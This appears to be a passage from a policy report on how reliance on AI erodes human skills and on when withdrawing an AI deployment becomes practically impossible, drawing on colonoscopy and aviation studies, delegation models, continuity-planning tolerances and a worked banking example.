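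But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. Detection rates fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest, as would happen if some of those rates had been high by luck. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a lower share than before the AI was introduced. Either their own searching had become so much worse that the AI only partly made up for it, or the later patients and conditions were different.

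Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians other than this study.

It is also unclear whether the doctors had lost skill or attention. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. A doctor who knows the AI will be back tomorrow may look less carefully today, and might improve immediately if it were withdrawn permanently. The study could not test this because the Polish centres kept using the system.

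### What happened after the AI was removed

A Norwegian trial did remove the AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed colonoscopies before using an AI system, then with it, then without it. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Across 5,013 examinations, the researchers recorded how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

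| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was withdrawn differed significantly from its rate before the AI was introduced. Three of the experienced doctors did better than at the start and three did worse. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline, if real, may disappear once the AI is withdrawn.

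That is encouraging, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3 percent to about 23 percent, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase, one only 14. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining ordinary experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden some harm from the AI.

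The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. A harder test would involve doctors who had used AI for years and whose results had improved greatly with it.

The longest relevant study that Pedersen and colleagues discuss, by Okumura and colleagues, covered three years. It found that doctors' detection without AI held steady after a hospital introduced AI. But doctors can improve or decline over three years for many other reasons.

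### Why some skills last longer than others

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have worked with AI. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues examined how this had affected pilots' ability to fly by hand. They put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varied the level of automation, introduced failures and graded their performance.

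According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Use It or Lose It*, the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Casner, speaking to Inside Science, compared hand-eye skills to riding a bicycle, which people tend to remember once they have learned it well. Thinking through an unfamiliar situation, by contrast, takes deliberate effort.

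Sixteen pilots is a small sample, and the researchers had no scores from before the pilots began using automation. Hand-flying can suffer too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand and concluded that fine motor skills decline without practice. Perhaps pilots can still control an aircraft safely long after those skills have weakened.

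Older research is mostly consistent with Casner's findings. Prophet's 1976 review of flying skills found that well-learned motor skills generally lasted, while remembering procedures, making calculations and keeping track of position got much worse after a few months without practice. In 1998, Arthur and colleagues combined results from dozens of studies and found that people lost more skill the longer they went without practice, and lost more on mental tasks than on physical ones. Much of the work that organisations now give to language models is mental, so the skills it requires probably fade faster than physical ones.

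A skill that has faded is usually quicker to relearn than it was to learn. Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in 1885 by memorising lists of meaningless syllables and later timing how long he took to relearn them. Relearning took about a third less time after a day and about a fifth less after a month. He saved time even on lists he could no longer recite. In 1984 Harry Bahrick reported tests of people who had studied Spanish at school up to fifty years earlier. They forgot a good deal in the first few years, but much of what remained lasted for decades.

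We can't estimate from these studies how many weeks an out-of-practice clerk would need to relearn settling insurance claims, because that work doesn't closely resemble remembering syllables or school Spanish. But the studies do give us a reason to expect that the clerk would need fewer weeks than a new recruit. Learning colonoscopy from scratch takes hundreds of examinations. Pedersen and colleagues cite thresholds of 325 in male patients and 539 in female patients for trainees to reach adequate detection. An experienced doctor whose detection rate had slipped would presumably need far fewer.

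Some apparent cases of skill loss are really gaps in training. Writers on automation often cite Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its automatic systems returned control to the crew, as an example of skill loss. But the accident report, quoted in *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, lists the absence of any training in manual flying at high altitude among the contributing causes. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem that automation takes away the routine work in which operators keep up their skills and leaves them to handle the emergencies in which they need those skills most.

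### People who would rather not work without AI

The clearest evidence of unwillingness to work without AI comes from experienced programmers. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had found that experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. In August 2025 it began a second experiment with 57 developers (METR, 2026). As in the first, developers listed tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI.

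This time, between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held some tasks back from random assignment because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from 150 dollars an hour to 50, which probably made people choosier. METR concluded that its results were too distorted to give a reliable estimate of how much AI now speeds developers up.

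None of this shows that the developers had forgotten how to program. They had a median of ten years' experience, and many did complete AI-free tasks. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 by hand, but still expected to be able to finish them by hand. Another complained of the effort rather than an inability to do the work, comparing working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

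Unwillingness to work without AI is a switching cost for an organisation that has to withdraw a model. The organisation can pay people more, order them to work without AI or accept that some will leave. METR suggests shorter, more intense experiments and possibly higher pay to get developers to comply. But unwillingness can turn into inability, because a programmer who avoids every 20-hour task for five years gets no practice at them.

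Some people assigned to work without AI use it anyway, which can spoil experiments on skill. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 percent of the no-AI group used AI, and in a second pilot about 25 percent did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Participants were being paid to finish an unfamiliar task, so some may have used AI because they couldn't do the task without it, and others because they were in a hurry. An employer who asks staff to try a week without AI could misread the results in the same way unless someone checks that they didn't use it.

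Lost confidence is the hardest of the four problems to find in the research. Shen and Tamkin mention a survey by Lee and colleagues in which knowledge workers reported less effort and less confidence when using generative AI, but such a survey cannot establish whether AI caused the doubt or whether the doubt was justified. A simple test would be to have people do the work unaided and predict their marks before seeing them. Those who expected to fail but passed would still have the skill.

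### A model of skill loss that is hard to reverse

The strongest claim that people will be unable to go back comes from a mathematical model. In Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, human capability collapses once AI becomes good enough, and the collapse is practically irreversible. Two equations describe how capability and delegation change over time:

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

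d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + *δD*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

Here *H* is human capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. *K* is the AI's capability on the same scale as *H*, and *D̄* is the average delegation in the population. Four Greek letters set how fast people learn (*α*), forget (*β*), adopt AI when it is better (*γ*) and copy others who use it (*δ*). *ε* is a small number, normally 0.01, that lets people learn a little even when their capability is zero.

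In the first equation, people learn only from the share of tasks they still do themselves, 1 − *D*, and learning slows as they approach full capability. They forget faster the more they delegate. In the second equation, they delegate more when the AI is better than they are or when others are delegating. Delegation can therefore reinforce itself, because people who delegate lose skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison.

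Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps at different values of *K*. Average final capability was above 0.8 when *K* was below 0.8, but fell to 0.594 at *K* = 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. They place the threshold near 0.85 because capability falls most steeply there. They also estimate *K* for real models by dividing a model's scores on four benchmarks by those of human experts. On that measure GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, so AI would have crossed the threshold more than three years ago.

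The figure of 0.85 depends on where the simulated people start, at a capability of about 0.8 with 10 percent of tasks delegated. An AI with *K* = 0.85 is already better than they are, so they begin delegating at once. Without random variation, the equations have no threshold at 0.85. For any *K* below 1, there are two stable outcomes, full capability with no delegation and no capability with complete delegation, and the starting point determines which one people reach. In their supplement, Park and colleagues show that a population starting at a capability of 0.95 with 2 percent delegation keeps nearly all its capability for every *K* below 1. They describe the threshold as a hypothesis derived from the model, and no one has observed it in practice.

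### Does learning depend on the skill that is left?

The claim of near-irreversibility comes from the factor *H* + *ε* in the first equation, which makes learning roughly proportional to *H*, the skill a person still has. Without *ε*, a person whose *H* is zero would never learn, however much they practised. With *ε* at 0.01, they would learn, but extremely slowly at first.

Even so, the equation predicts a recovery once the AI has gone. Setting *D* to zero, the time needed to get from capability *H*₀ to *H*₁ is

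*t* = ln[(*H*₁ + *ε*)(1 − *H*₀) / ((*H*₀ + *ε*)(1 − *H*₁))] / (*α*(1 + *ε*)).

At the simulations' learning rate of 0.05, going from zero to half of full capability takes about 92 time units. The supplement gives about 2,000, the value of 1/(*αε*). That figure is based on the slow initial pace and doesn't account for learning speeding up as skill returns. Elsewhere the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 units, which is much closer to 92.

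Most simulated people do not fall to zero. At *K* = 0.90 they end with a capability of about 0.16. If someone then switched off the AI, they would recover, by the same formula, to 0.5 in 32 time units and to their original 0.8 in 59, well under the 200 steps over which they had declined. People in the model are trapped because they keep delegating while the AI is available. The trap is much weaker evidence about what happens after a withdrawal, when they can no longer delegate.

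Real people also learn from others. Everyone who can read a policy document or inspect a bowel once lacked the skill and got started with help from a teacher, a book or a school. None of Shen and Tamkin's programmers had used Trio before, yet those without AI averaged 67 percent on a quiz about it within the hour. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which learners who received written help with mathematics problems improved by 17 percent, compared with 1.85 percent for those who received none.

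Suppose teaching adds *τ*(1 − *H*) to learning in the model, so that even someone with no skill left can learn. With *τ* = 0.02, teaching alone would bring someone from zero to half capability in about 35 time units. With forgetting at the simulations' rate of 0.03, even people who delegated everything would settle at a capability of 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.03) = 0.4 as long as the lessons continued. The value of *τ* is invented, but any value above zero prevents capability from staying at zero.

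This objection is weaker when a whole profession has stopped doing the work, because teaching depends on other people still having the skill. Park and colleagues partly allow for this by considering values of *ε* up to 0.25 for individuals, who retain traces of what they knew, and 0.01 for institutions that have lost a capability. At 0.25, their recovery time falls from 77.8 units to 28. Books and recordings would survive the loss of the last expert, but learning from them alone would probably be slower, especially for a skill that depends on judgement.

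The model's data don't establish how fast people recover. Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate in each of four fields from a single measured decline. For colonoscopy, a relative fall of 21 percent over 12 weeks gives −ln(0.79)/12, or about 0.02 a week. A straight line or any other falling curve could pass through the same two points, and they acknowledge that this leaves no degrees of freedom to test the model. The 21 percent is the Polish result, which is itself uncertain. The rate for education comes from the Turkish students, who had learned less than the control group rather than forgotten what they knew. For aviation, Park and colleagues treat 38 percent of pilots failing a task as a 38 percent loss of capability.

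They also fitted the model to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption to represent delegation, and the fit is close. But the scores come from PISA, an international test taken by different fifteen-year-olds each time, so they cannot show whether any individual forgot what they had learned. Schools and curricula also changed during those years, and the pandemic began.

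Park and colleagues' warning that a society might need centuries to recover from a decade of delegation is not based on any measurement of recovery. Recovery depends on the learning rate, which is 1.0 in their paper's four single-point estimates, 0.05 in its simulations and 0.013 in its PISA analysis. At those rates, getting from zero to half capability would take about 5, 92 or 350 time units respectively, and the length of a unit varies from weeks to years.

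### How long researchers have watched

Researchers have found that people perform some tasks worse unaided after using AI, but nobody has shown that the loss is permanent. The evidence covers short periods: the Polish comparison covered three months after AI was introduced, Shen and Tamkin's experiment took about an hour, and the experienced Norwegian doctors used AI for only months. No study has followed people who handed most of a job to AI for five or ten years and then had to take it back.

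Records of AI use alone will not fill this gap. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that data from AI services cover enormous numbers of people but mostly show them using skills they already have. Controlled experiments can measure whether people are learning, but only on a small scale. A company's usage statistics could look healthy even if its senior staff were checking the model's work expertly while its junior staff learned nothing.

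An organisation could collect better evidence itself. The insurance office could give each clerk ten old claims to settle without AI, mark the letters, and repeat the exercise every week for two months. If a clerk's scores rose quickly, that would suggest the skill was only rusty, and the number of weeks the scores took to recover would give an estimate of how long it takes to restore. Persistently low scores would suggest that the clerk had never learned the work and needed teaching. The office would do well to run this test before its experienced clerks retire, because it needs them to mark the letters.

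## Where does costly withdrawal become practically impossible?

The insurance office needs five months to get people answering its letters again. Whether that is too long depends on how much warning it gets and how long its customers can wait. If the supplier closes the model in a month and the law allows eight weeks for a reply, the office has about three months and will miss the deadline. If the supplier gives six months' notice, the office can be ready before the model stops, with the same work and the same wages.

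### How long a service can be down

People who plan for fires, floods and computer failures already have a name for how long users can wait. *MTD*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines "maximum tolerable downtime" as the time a process can be disrupted without significant harm to the organisation's mission. ISO 22301, the international standard for business continuity, has a close equivalent, the "maximum tolerable period of disruption", which the University of Oxford's *Business Continuity* glossary explains as the time it would take for the harm from an interruption to become unacceptable.

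According to BSI (2024), the British standards body, the standard also sets a minimum level of service that an organisation finds acceptable during a disruption. A planner needs both figures, because a figure of two days is of little use until somebody has decided whether a bank that processes a third of its payments counts as open.

British financial regulation combines the two in the "impact tolerance", the most disruption to an important service that a firm can tolerate. *Impact tolerances*, from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, requires every tolerance to include a length of time. A firm may add other measures, such as a minimum percentage of normal capacity. The tolerance has to hold at peak times. Firms must assume that the disruption will happen, whatever its cause or probability, so a board's belief that its AI supplier would never cut it off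 does not justify a longer time limit.

The answer also depends on whose harm counts. NIST's definition concerns the organisation's own mission. The PRA considers the firm's safety and soundness, insurance policyholders and, for some firms, the stability of the financial system. The Financial Conduct Authority includes intolerable harm to any one or more of the firm's clients, according to Forvis Mazars' *Operational resilience*. A bank might survive a week without making payments, while a customer with no savings might be unable to buy food on the second day. In this report, tolerance means the longest interruption or deepest reduction in service that both users and operator can survive, so the customer's two-day limit applies.

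Restoring a service includes checking it. *DR Capability Considerations*, from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, separates the time a system may stay unavailable from the time needed to verify the system and its data. Denmark's debt collectors stalled at the verification stage.

### A test for practical impossibility

Let *R* be the restoration time, *n* the notice and *T* the tolerance, all in the same units. If the operator starts work on the day of the decision, the non-AI service is ready in time when

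*R* ≤ *n* + *T*.

A withdrawal is practically impossible for an actor if, with the resources it can raise and the authority it has, no path to minimum service meets this condition. This test is a synthesis, and no regulator has adopted it. The concepts of tolerance and minimum service come from continuity planning, which is mostly about outages, and those arrive without warning. A withdrawal may come with notice, and work done during the notice period counts toward meeting the condition. The path can be substitution or reversion, unless the reason for the withdrawal rules one out.

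Few organisations can choose how much notice they get. Fable 5's users got less than five hours. It therefore helps to rearrange the condition and calculate *R* − *T*, the shortest notice the organisation could cope with. For the insurance office, that is about three months, so a contract that lets the supplier leave with 30 days' notice gives the office about two months too little.

The notice period also keeps running during a dispute. Delaying in the hope of a settlement, as one federal agency planned to do with Claude, is much riskier for an organisation whose restoration time is nearly as long as its notice period.

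The resources that matter are those the actor could raise in time, which may be more than it has today. Canada's Phoenix managers never formally asked for more money, so they did not find out how much they could have raised. But an organisation can also count the same resource twice. Hamlin (2017) points out in *Feasibility Four Ways* that actions may be feasible separately but not together. A bank with 15 suitable engineers might be able to rebuild either its fraud checks or its credit scoring in nine months, but if ordered to withdraw both, it would need 30 engineers to rebuild them in that time.

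A lack of authority can block a withdrawal path that is otherwise ready, as when European trade rules kept Germany from banning leaded petrol. If a regulator can waive the rule in three weeks, the path takes up to three weeks longer and may still fit within the notice period, but if only a parliament can change the rule, the delay alone may exceed that period.

Failing the test means that switching the system off will leave users without a minimum service for longer than they can stand. Switching it off is still possible, and may be the better choice. The PRA accepts that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for example when a firm cannot be sure that its data are sound.

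### Dependencies with no working alternative

Jonathan Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) that continuity rules already apply to AI in British banks, but that firms often overlook this. Shelby observes that most AI governance focuses on whether a system is safe, fair and well documented. A firm can meet all three standards and still have no way to keep its service running without the system.

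Shelby sorts AI dependencies into three classes. A dependency is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or supplier with acceptable effort and time. It is degradable if the service could fall back on a reduced or non-AI path, such as manual work or fixed rules, within its impact tolerance. It is irreducible if there is no viable fallback. Shelby combines these classes with how critical the AI is to the service to produce four tiers.

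| Tier | Criticality | Class | Shelby's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Tell the board, plan an exit and try to build an alternative |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without the AI and rehearse the change |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain it and watch for its spread into critical services |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Ordinary monitoring |

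If the fallback is "fictional", as Canada's was for Phoenix, Shelby treats the dependency as irreducible, however the firm's register classifies it. A real fallback can also become fictional. Shelby gives the example of a Tier 2 customer-service chatbot backed by a contact centre with enough staff to take over. Managers will be tempted to cut those staff because the chatbot is doing well. If they cut too many, the chatbot moves towards Tier 1 even though the system itself hasn't changed.

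The tiers help an organisation decide where to look, but they leave out some of what it needs to know about withdrawal. Tier 2 includes both services with a second AI supplier and services with trained staff, although only the latter could revert to people. The tiers also don't specify times. "Acceptable time" could mean an hour or a year, and a dependency that is irreducible today may not be next year. Shelby acknowledges that the classification is qualitative and suggests a future score for the effort and time that substitution takes. The shortest workable notice, *R* − *T*, could supply the time component.

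Shelby also wants tolerances to cover wrong answers, because an AI system can keep responding promptly as its answers get worse. In one example, a lender moves into a new group of customers and its credit-scoring model misjudges more and more of them while passing every availability check. A firm that withdraws such a model may have used up its tolerance before the withdrawal starts. If a fraud monitor with a two-day tolerance stopped working properly on Monday and the bank finds out on Friday, customers have already had four days of bad service.

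### A bank that scrapped its old rules

Shelby also gives the example of a bank that replaces its rules engine, which checks payments against fixed rules, with a machine-learning model. If the bank has scrapped the old engine and has no equivalent, the model is in Tier 1. Shelby gives no figures, so the ones below are invented.

Suppose customers can manage for two days without payments. Rebuilding a rules engine costs 12 million and takes nine months: two to write the rules, four to build the software and three to run it beside the model on live payments and correct its mistakes.

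The bank needs nine months to withdraw the model. If a regulator orders it off tonight, the bank has only two days, so withdrawal is practically impossible. With a year's notice, the bank would finish with three months to spare. Withdrawal would then be costly but possible, and the exit rule can help decide whether it is worth 12 million.

Money can buy some time. Extra engineers could build the software in two months instead of four, which cuts the total to seven months and raises the cost to 20 million. They can't shorten the trial, because the bank has to see how the rules cope with three month-ends. So the price depends on the notice:

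| Notice | Cheapest way to be ready | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Normal pace | 12 million |
| 8 months | Extra engineers | 20 million |
| 6 months | None | No price is enough |

The bank could also lower the minimum service. Suppose it can set up a crude filter in six weeks that refuses every payment above 500 to a new recipient. The filter would anger many honest customers, but wages and rent would go through. If the regulator accepts it for a year, the bank can withdraw the model with six weeks' notice. People who disagree about whether the bank can withdraw its model may be disagreeing about whether this filter is good enough.

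Now suppose that the bank does nothing for a few years. The people who wrote the old rules leave, payment formats change, and each year adds a month and a half to the restoration time. At the normal pace, after *t* years,

*R* = 9 + 1.5*t* months.

A year's notice plus two days is about 12.07 months. *R* reaches that when *t* = 3.07 / 1.5, or just over two years. From then on, the bank can meet a one-year deadline only by paying for extra engineers. Their work saves two months, so the bank can still meet the deadline until about 3.4 years have passed. After that, it cannot withdraw in time however much it spends.

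The date depends heavily on the rate of decay. If restoration time grows by half a month a year, twelve months' notice would be enough for about six years at the normal pace. If it grows by three months a year, that notice would be enough for only one year. In practice, decay is probably uneven. If only two people remember why the old rules made certain exceptions, and both retire in the same summer, restoration time may rise by six months at once. Neither the model nor its contract would change, so the bank would notice only if it were measuring its restoration time.

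Delay after an order has a similar effect. If the order comes today with a year's notice and the bank spends the first four months appealing, it has eight months left and must pay the higher price. If it spends six months appealing, it can no longer be ready in time.

### Is an impossible withdrawal just a very expensive one?

An economist might say that the bank can withdraw the deployment tonight if it pays enough. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) considers the same argument about environmental harm, that there may be no clear line between the reversible and the irreversible, and that the question is "not whether some effect can be reversed, but instead at what cost". People can replant a lost forest if they spend enough. The bank could likewise buy a competitor that had kept its rules engine, or compensate every customer for nine months without payments.

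The objection that withdrawal is always possible at a high enough price is useful because it makes people search harder for a way out. If a competitor would process the bank's payments from Thursday for a large fee, the bank can withdraw within its tolerance, and it was wrong to call withdrawal impossible. But money helps only if somebody can deliver before the deadline. Nobody can sell the bank three months of trial results by Thursday, and buying another bank would normally take months of negotiation and approval. The price may also be more than the bank could borrow, which leaves it without a way out even if a larger institution could pay.

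Compensation, by contrast, pays people for the loss of the service without restoring it. Whether that is good enough depends on what they lose. Sunstein's two conceptions of irreversible harm help in judging this.

Sunstein's first conception is about option value, the value of being able to change course later. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher had imagined a choice between preserving a redwood forest and clearing it for timber. If the forest's value is still uncertain and more information is coming, it is worth paying something to leave it standing. The bank's old rules engine was an option of this kind, and keeping it in working order might have been worth the money even if the bank never used it. This reasoning helps estimate how much to spend on keeping a way out, so it is most useful while there still is one.

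The second conception is about losses that money does not measure well. People who mourn an extinct species do not think of it as equivalent to some sum. The bank can probably compensate customers who pay their rent a week late, but if a hospital cannot sort its emergency patients without an AI system and some of them die, paying their families does not undo the loss. "Very expensive" would describe that withdrawal poorly, even if the hospital could restore the old procedure by spring.

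Neither conception automatically favours keeping the system. Sunstein warns that every option in a decision can cause irreversible harm, and keeping a faulty triage model may also kill patients. He also notes that economists often call an investment irreversible because its cost is sunk. By that definition, nearly every AI deployment is irreversible once the office has paid its consultant, even one it could withdraw tomorrow without objection.

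Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, keeps much of the economist's view but adds time. He treats reversibility as a matter of degree, from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility at the far end. He proposes measuring how revocable an action is by the cost of revoking it, which changes over time. The bank's withdrawal costs also change over time, until withdrawal is no longer possible. Verbruggen adds that people must first settle whether a substitute has to be identical or only perform the same function, a question that the crude payment filter raises.

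Political philosophers separately debate what it means for something to be feasible. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, treat feasibility as a relation between agents, the actions and outcomes they pursue, and their circumstances. Under their first test, an outcome is infeasible for someone if a hard constraint rules it out. Their second test compares how likely people are to succeed if they try, given the soft constraints. Hard constraints include logic and the laws of nature, while soft ones include economic conditions, institutions, culture and other people's motivation (Silva 2019, *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*).

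Neither list includes an agent's own reluctance, so a manager who could hire 34 clerks but is reluctant to pay them faces no constraint.

Under this account, feasibility can also change over time. Someone who knows no Portuguese cannot speak it fluently today but may be able to after studying. The bank is in a similar position tonight, because it could have a rules engine next year but cannot finish nine months' work by morning.

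Shortages of staff and money are harder to classify. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith would call many of them soft, because people can eventually overcome them. The philosopher David Wiens objects that resources are finite and so set hard limits too. Silva replies that those limits differ from one agent to another. A US senator can help pass a health bill by voting for it, while a group of volunteers with day jobs might need years of campaigning to get the same result.

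Both points seem right for withdrawal. The bank's limits are real at its deadline, even if it might overcome them in ten years, and other banks may not share them. So a claim that withdrawal is impossible needs to specify the actor, the deadline and the minimum service. "This bank cannot stop using its model tonight and keep payments running" can be true even if banks in general could do without such models by next year.

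Whether withdrawal is feasible also depends on what people know. Hamlin distinguishes what physical resources and the true laws of science allow from what is feasible given current knowledge. Hamlin's example is space flight, which was not feasible in the early twentieth century for lack of knowledge. If a complete copy of the old rules is on a forgotten backup disk, the bank could restore its engine sooner than it thinks, but only if someone finds the disk. An organisation should search its archives before it declares withdrawal impossible.

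### Proposals for a general threshold

Several papers in 2026 proposed a point beyond which AI's effects can no longer be undone. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, calls it a "reversibility threshold". The paper imagines governments in about 2049 that have handed most decisions to AI systems more capable than today's. Human capacity to challenge those decisions changes each year according to

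*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ(1 − *δD*ₜ − *αu*ₜ).

Here *C* is human capacity, *D* is the share of decisions that people delegate, and *u* is 1 in a year when people do not use their capacity and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets the loss from delegation, *δ*, at 8 percent a year and the loss from disuse, *α*, at 9 percent, drawing on studies of outsourcing, organisational learning and memory. The threshold then arrives in 15 to 20 years, or in 8 to 50 years under other assumptions.

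Sahoo concludes that the threshold exists whichever rates one chooses, but the equation has no term that lets capacity grow. If people keep delegating a fixed share of decisions, capacity in the equation must therefore eventually fall below any level above zero. The crossing date also depends on the threshold's level. With full delegation and no practice, capacity falls by 17 percent a year, reaching half its starting level in under four years and a tenth in a little over twelve. Sahoo leaves the threshold's value for real institutions as an open question and lists, but does not measure, five possible signs of lost capacity, such as how often people challenge AI recommendations.

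The historical evidence is also weak. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered. Politicians may have preferred to spend the money elsewhere, so the fall does not show that they were unable to rebuild anything. Sahoo also describes it as a fall from about 86 to 52 percent of total federal spending, which cannot be right for a budget of several trillion dollars.

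Sahoo's threshold is based on price. Beyond it, an institution could in theory rebuild its expertise but would find the investment unattractive because AI is cheaper. For the bank, withdrawal would then be costly rather than practically impossible. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* combines the two categories, because it calls decisions irreversible when reversing them has a "large expected cost". Its examples include large financial sales, which a trader may be able to undo by buying the assets back at a loss, and the use of military force, which can cause deaths that nobody can reverse. The paper leaves it to later case studies and simulations to estimate when human oversight stops having any practical effect.

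Duseja (2026), in *Beyond Remediation*, comes closer to a usable definition with the "Systemic Irreversibility Baseline", which treats a harm as effectively irreversible when nobody can feasibly restore something functionally equivalent within a time that matters for governance. Much like the test for withdrawal, this definition includes a deadline and a minimum standard. It still needs numbers for each use, because the time that matters may be two days for payments and twenty years for a region that has lost its main employer. Below the baseline, regulators would rely on ordinary remedies or, for local but irreversible harm, strict liability. Above it, they would require safeguards in advance. Job losses from automation working as intended would be handled through economic policy.

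But Duseja's baseline measures the damage an AI system does, which is a poor guide to whether anyone can withdraw it. A chatbot that spreads a false accusation may permanently ruin someone's reputation, but its owner can switch it off in a minute. The bank cannot do without its payment monitor tonight, even if the monitor has never harmed anybody.

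## How does the answer change from a firm to a sector to a state?

The bank that scrapped its rules engine could rebuild one in nine months partly because it could hire engineers who had maintained similar engines elsewhere. If every bank in the country had scrapped its engine years ago, few such engineers would be left to hire, and the state might have to train new ones.

### Firms that hired people back

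Ford is the best-known firm to have sought that help. It installed more than 900 AI cameras in its plants to spot defects and used automated tools in vehicle design, according to Sellers (2026), in *Ford's 'gray beard' rehire is a warning shot for AI-first workforces*. Ford was disappointed with the results, and in June 2026 it said it had brought in or promoted about 350 experienced engineers. According to Stan (2026), in *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong*, Ford vice president Charles Poon said that veterans had left before they could pass their knowledge into the systems meant to replace them.

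Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) reports that Ford found the engineers over three years at other carmakers, at suppliers and among its own staff. Many headlines nevertheless called this rehiring. The article also traces the shortage to a 2019 restructuring that cut 7,000 jobs, so AI was not the only reason Ford had lost the expertise. Ford then rose from 23rd in 2023 to first among mass-market brands in J.D. Power's survey of faults in new cars, although it still leads the industry in recalls.

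Ford could hire skilled people from its competitors because those companies still employed them. It also repaired its AI deployment rather than withdrawing it. According to Sellers, the veterans' main job was to train younger staff and reprogram the AI tools.

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, didn't withdraw its AI either. Its customer-service chatbot was doing the work of about 700 agents when the company's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that focusing too much on cost had produced "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna started recruiting human agents again, but a spokesperson said it was "very much still AI-first". The company later told Hong (2026, *‘AI rebounding’*) that it had directly hired a "small number" of skilled people for complex and sensitive cases. Meanwhile, by the third quarter of 2025, the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents,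 according to Customer Experience Dive.

If Klarna had to go back entirely to human customer service, it would need about 853 more agents by its own measure, equal to 29 percent of the 2,907 employees it had left in 2025 (Entrepreneur, *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay*). Call-centre contractors could probably supply many of these agents, provided that enough of their other clients still paid for human agents.

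### How many employers ask people back?

In October 2026 SHL, a British company that sells employment tests, published a survey that asked employed adults, among other things, whether an employer had replaced them with AI and later wanted them back. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) describes the design. A research firm questioned 2,036 employed adults online in June and July, about half of them in the United States and half in Britain. Some 19 percent of the Americans and 13 percent of the British said this had happened to them. (The headline on Hong's article presents the American figure as a share of workers replaced by AI, but it is a share of everyone the firm questioned.)

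These percentages are hard to believe as estimates for a whole country. About 160 million Americans have jobs, and 19 percent of them would be about 30 million people. Hong reports that American employers blamed AI for 54,836 announced job cuts in 2025 and 121,401 in the first ten months of 2026, or about 176,000 in all. Employers don't announce every cut or always give the true reason, but the two sources would agree only if these announcements missed more than 99 percent of the cuts due to AI. Some respondents may have counted any reorganisation that involved AI, and others may have answered carelessly.

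The survey also recorded only invitations, so it does not show how many people went back. And SHL has a commercial interest in the conclusion that employers should assess their staff before cutting them.

Its figures on what people want in exchange for returning are more plausible. Of the workers an employer had asked back, 51 percent wanted a substantial pay rise, 42 percent wanted written guarantees of job security and 40 percent wanted to know how AI would affect the role. Only 8 percent of the workers replaced by AI would refuse to return under any circumstances. At that rate, if an insurance office invited 34 former clerks back, about three would refuse outright, and others would probably have retired or taken other jobs. In *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back* (Bussewitz, 2026), Lucy Beaumont, an SHL executive, says that many people don't want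 to return to a company that laid them off. That is compatible with the 8 percent figure if most of them would still come back for enough money.

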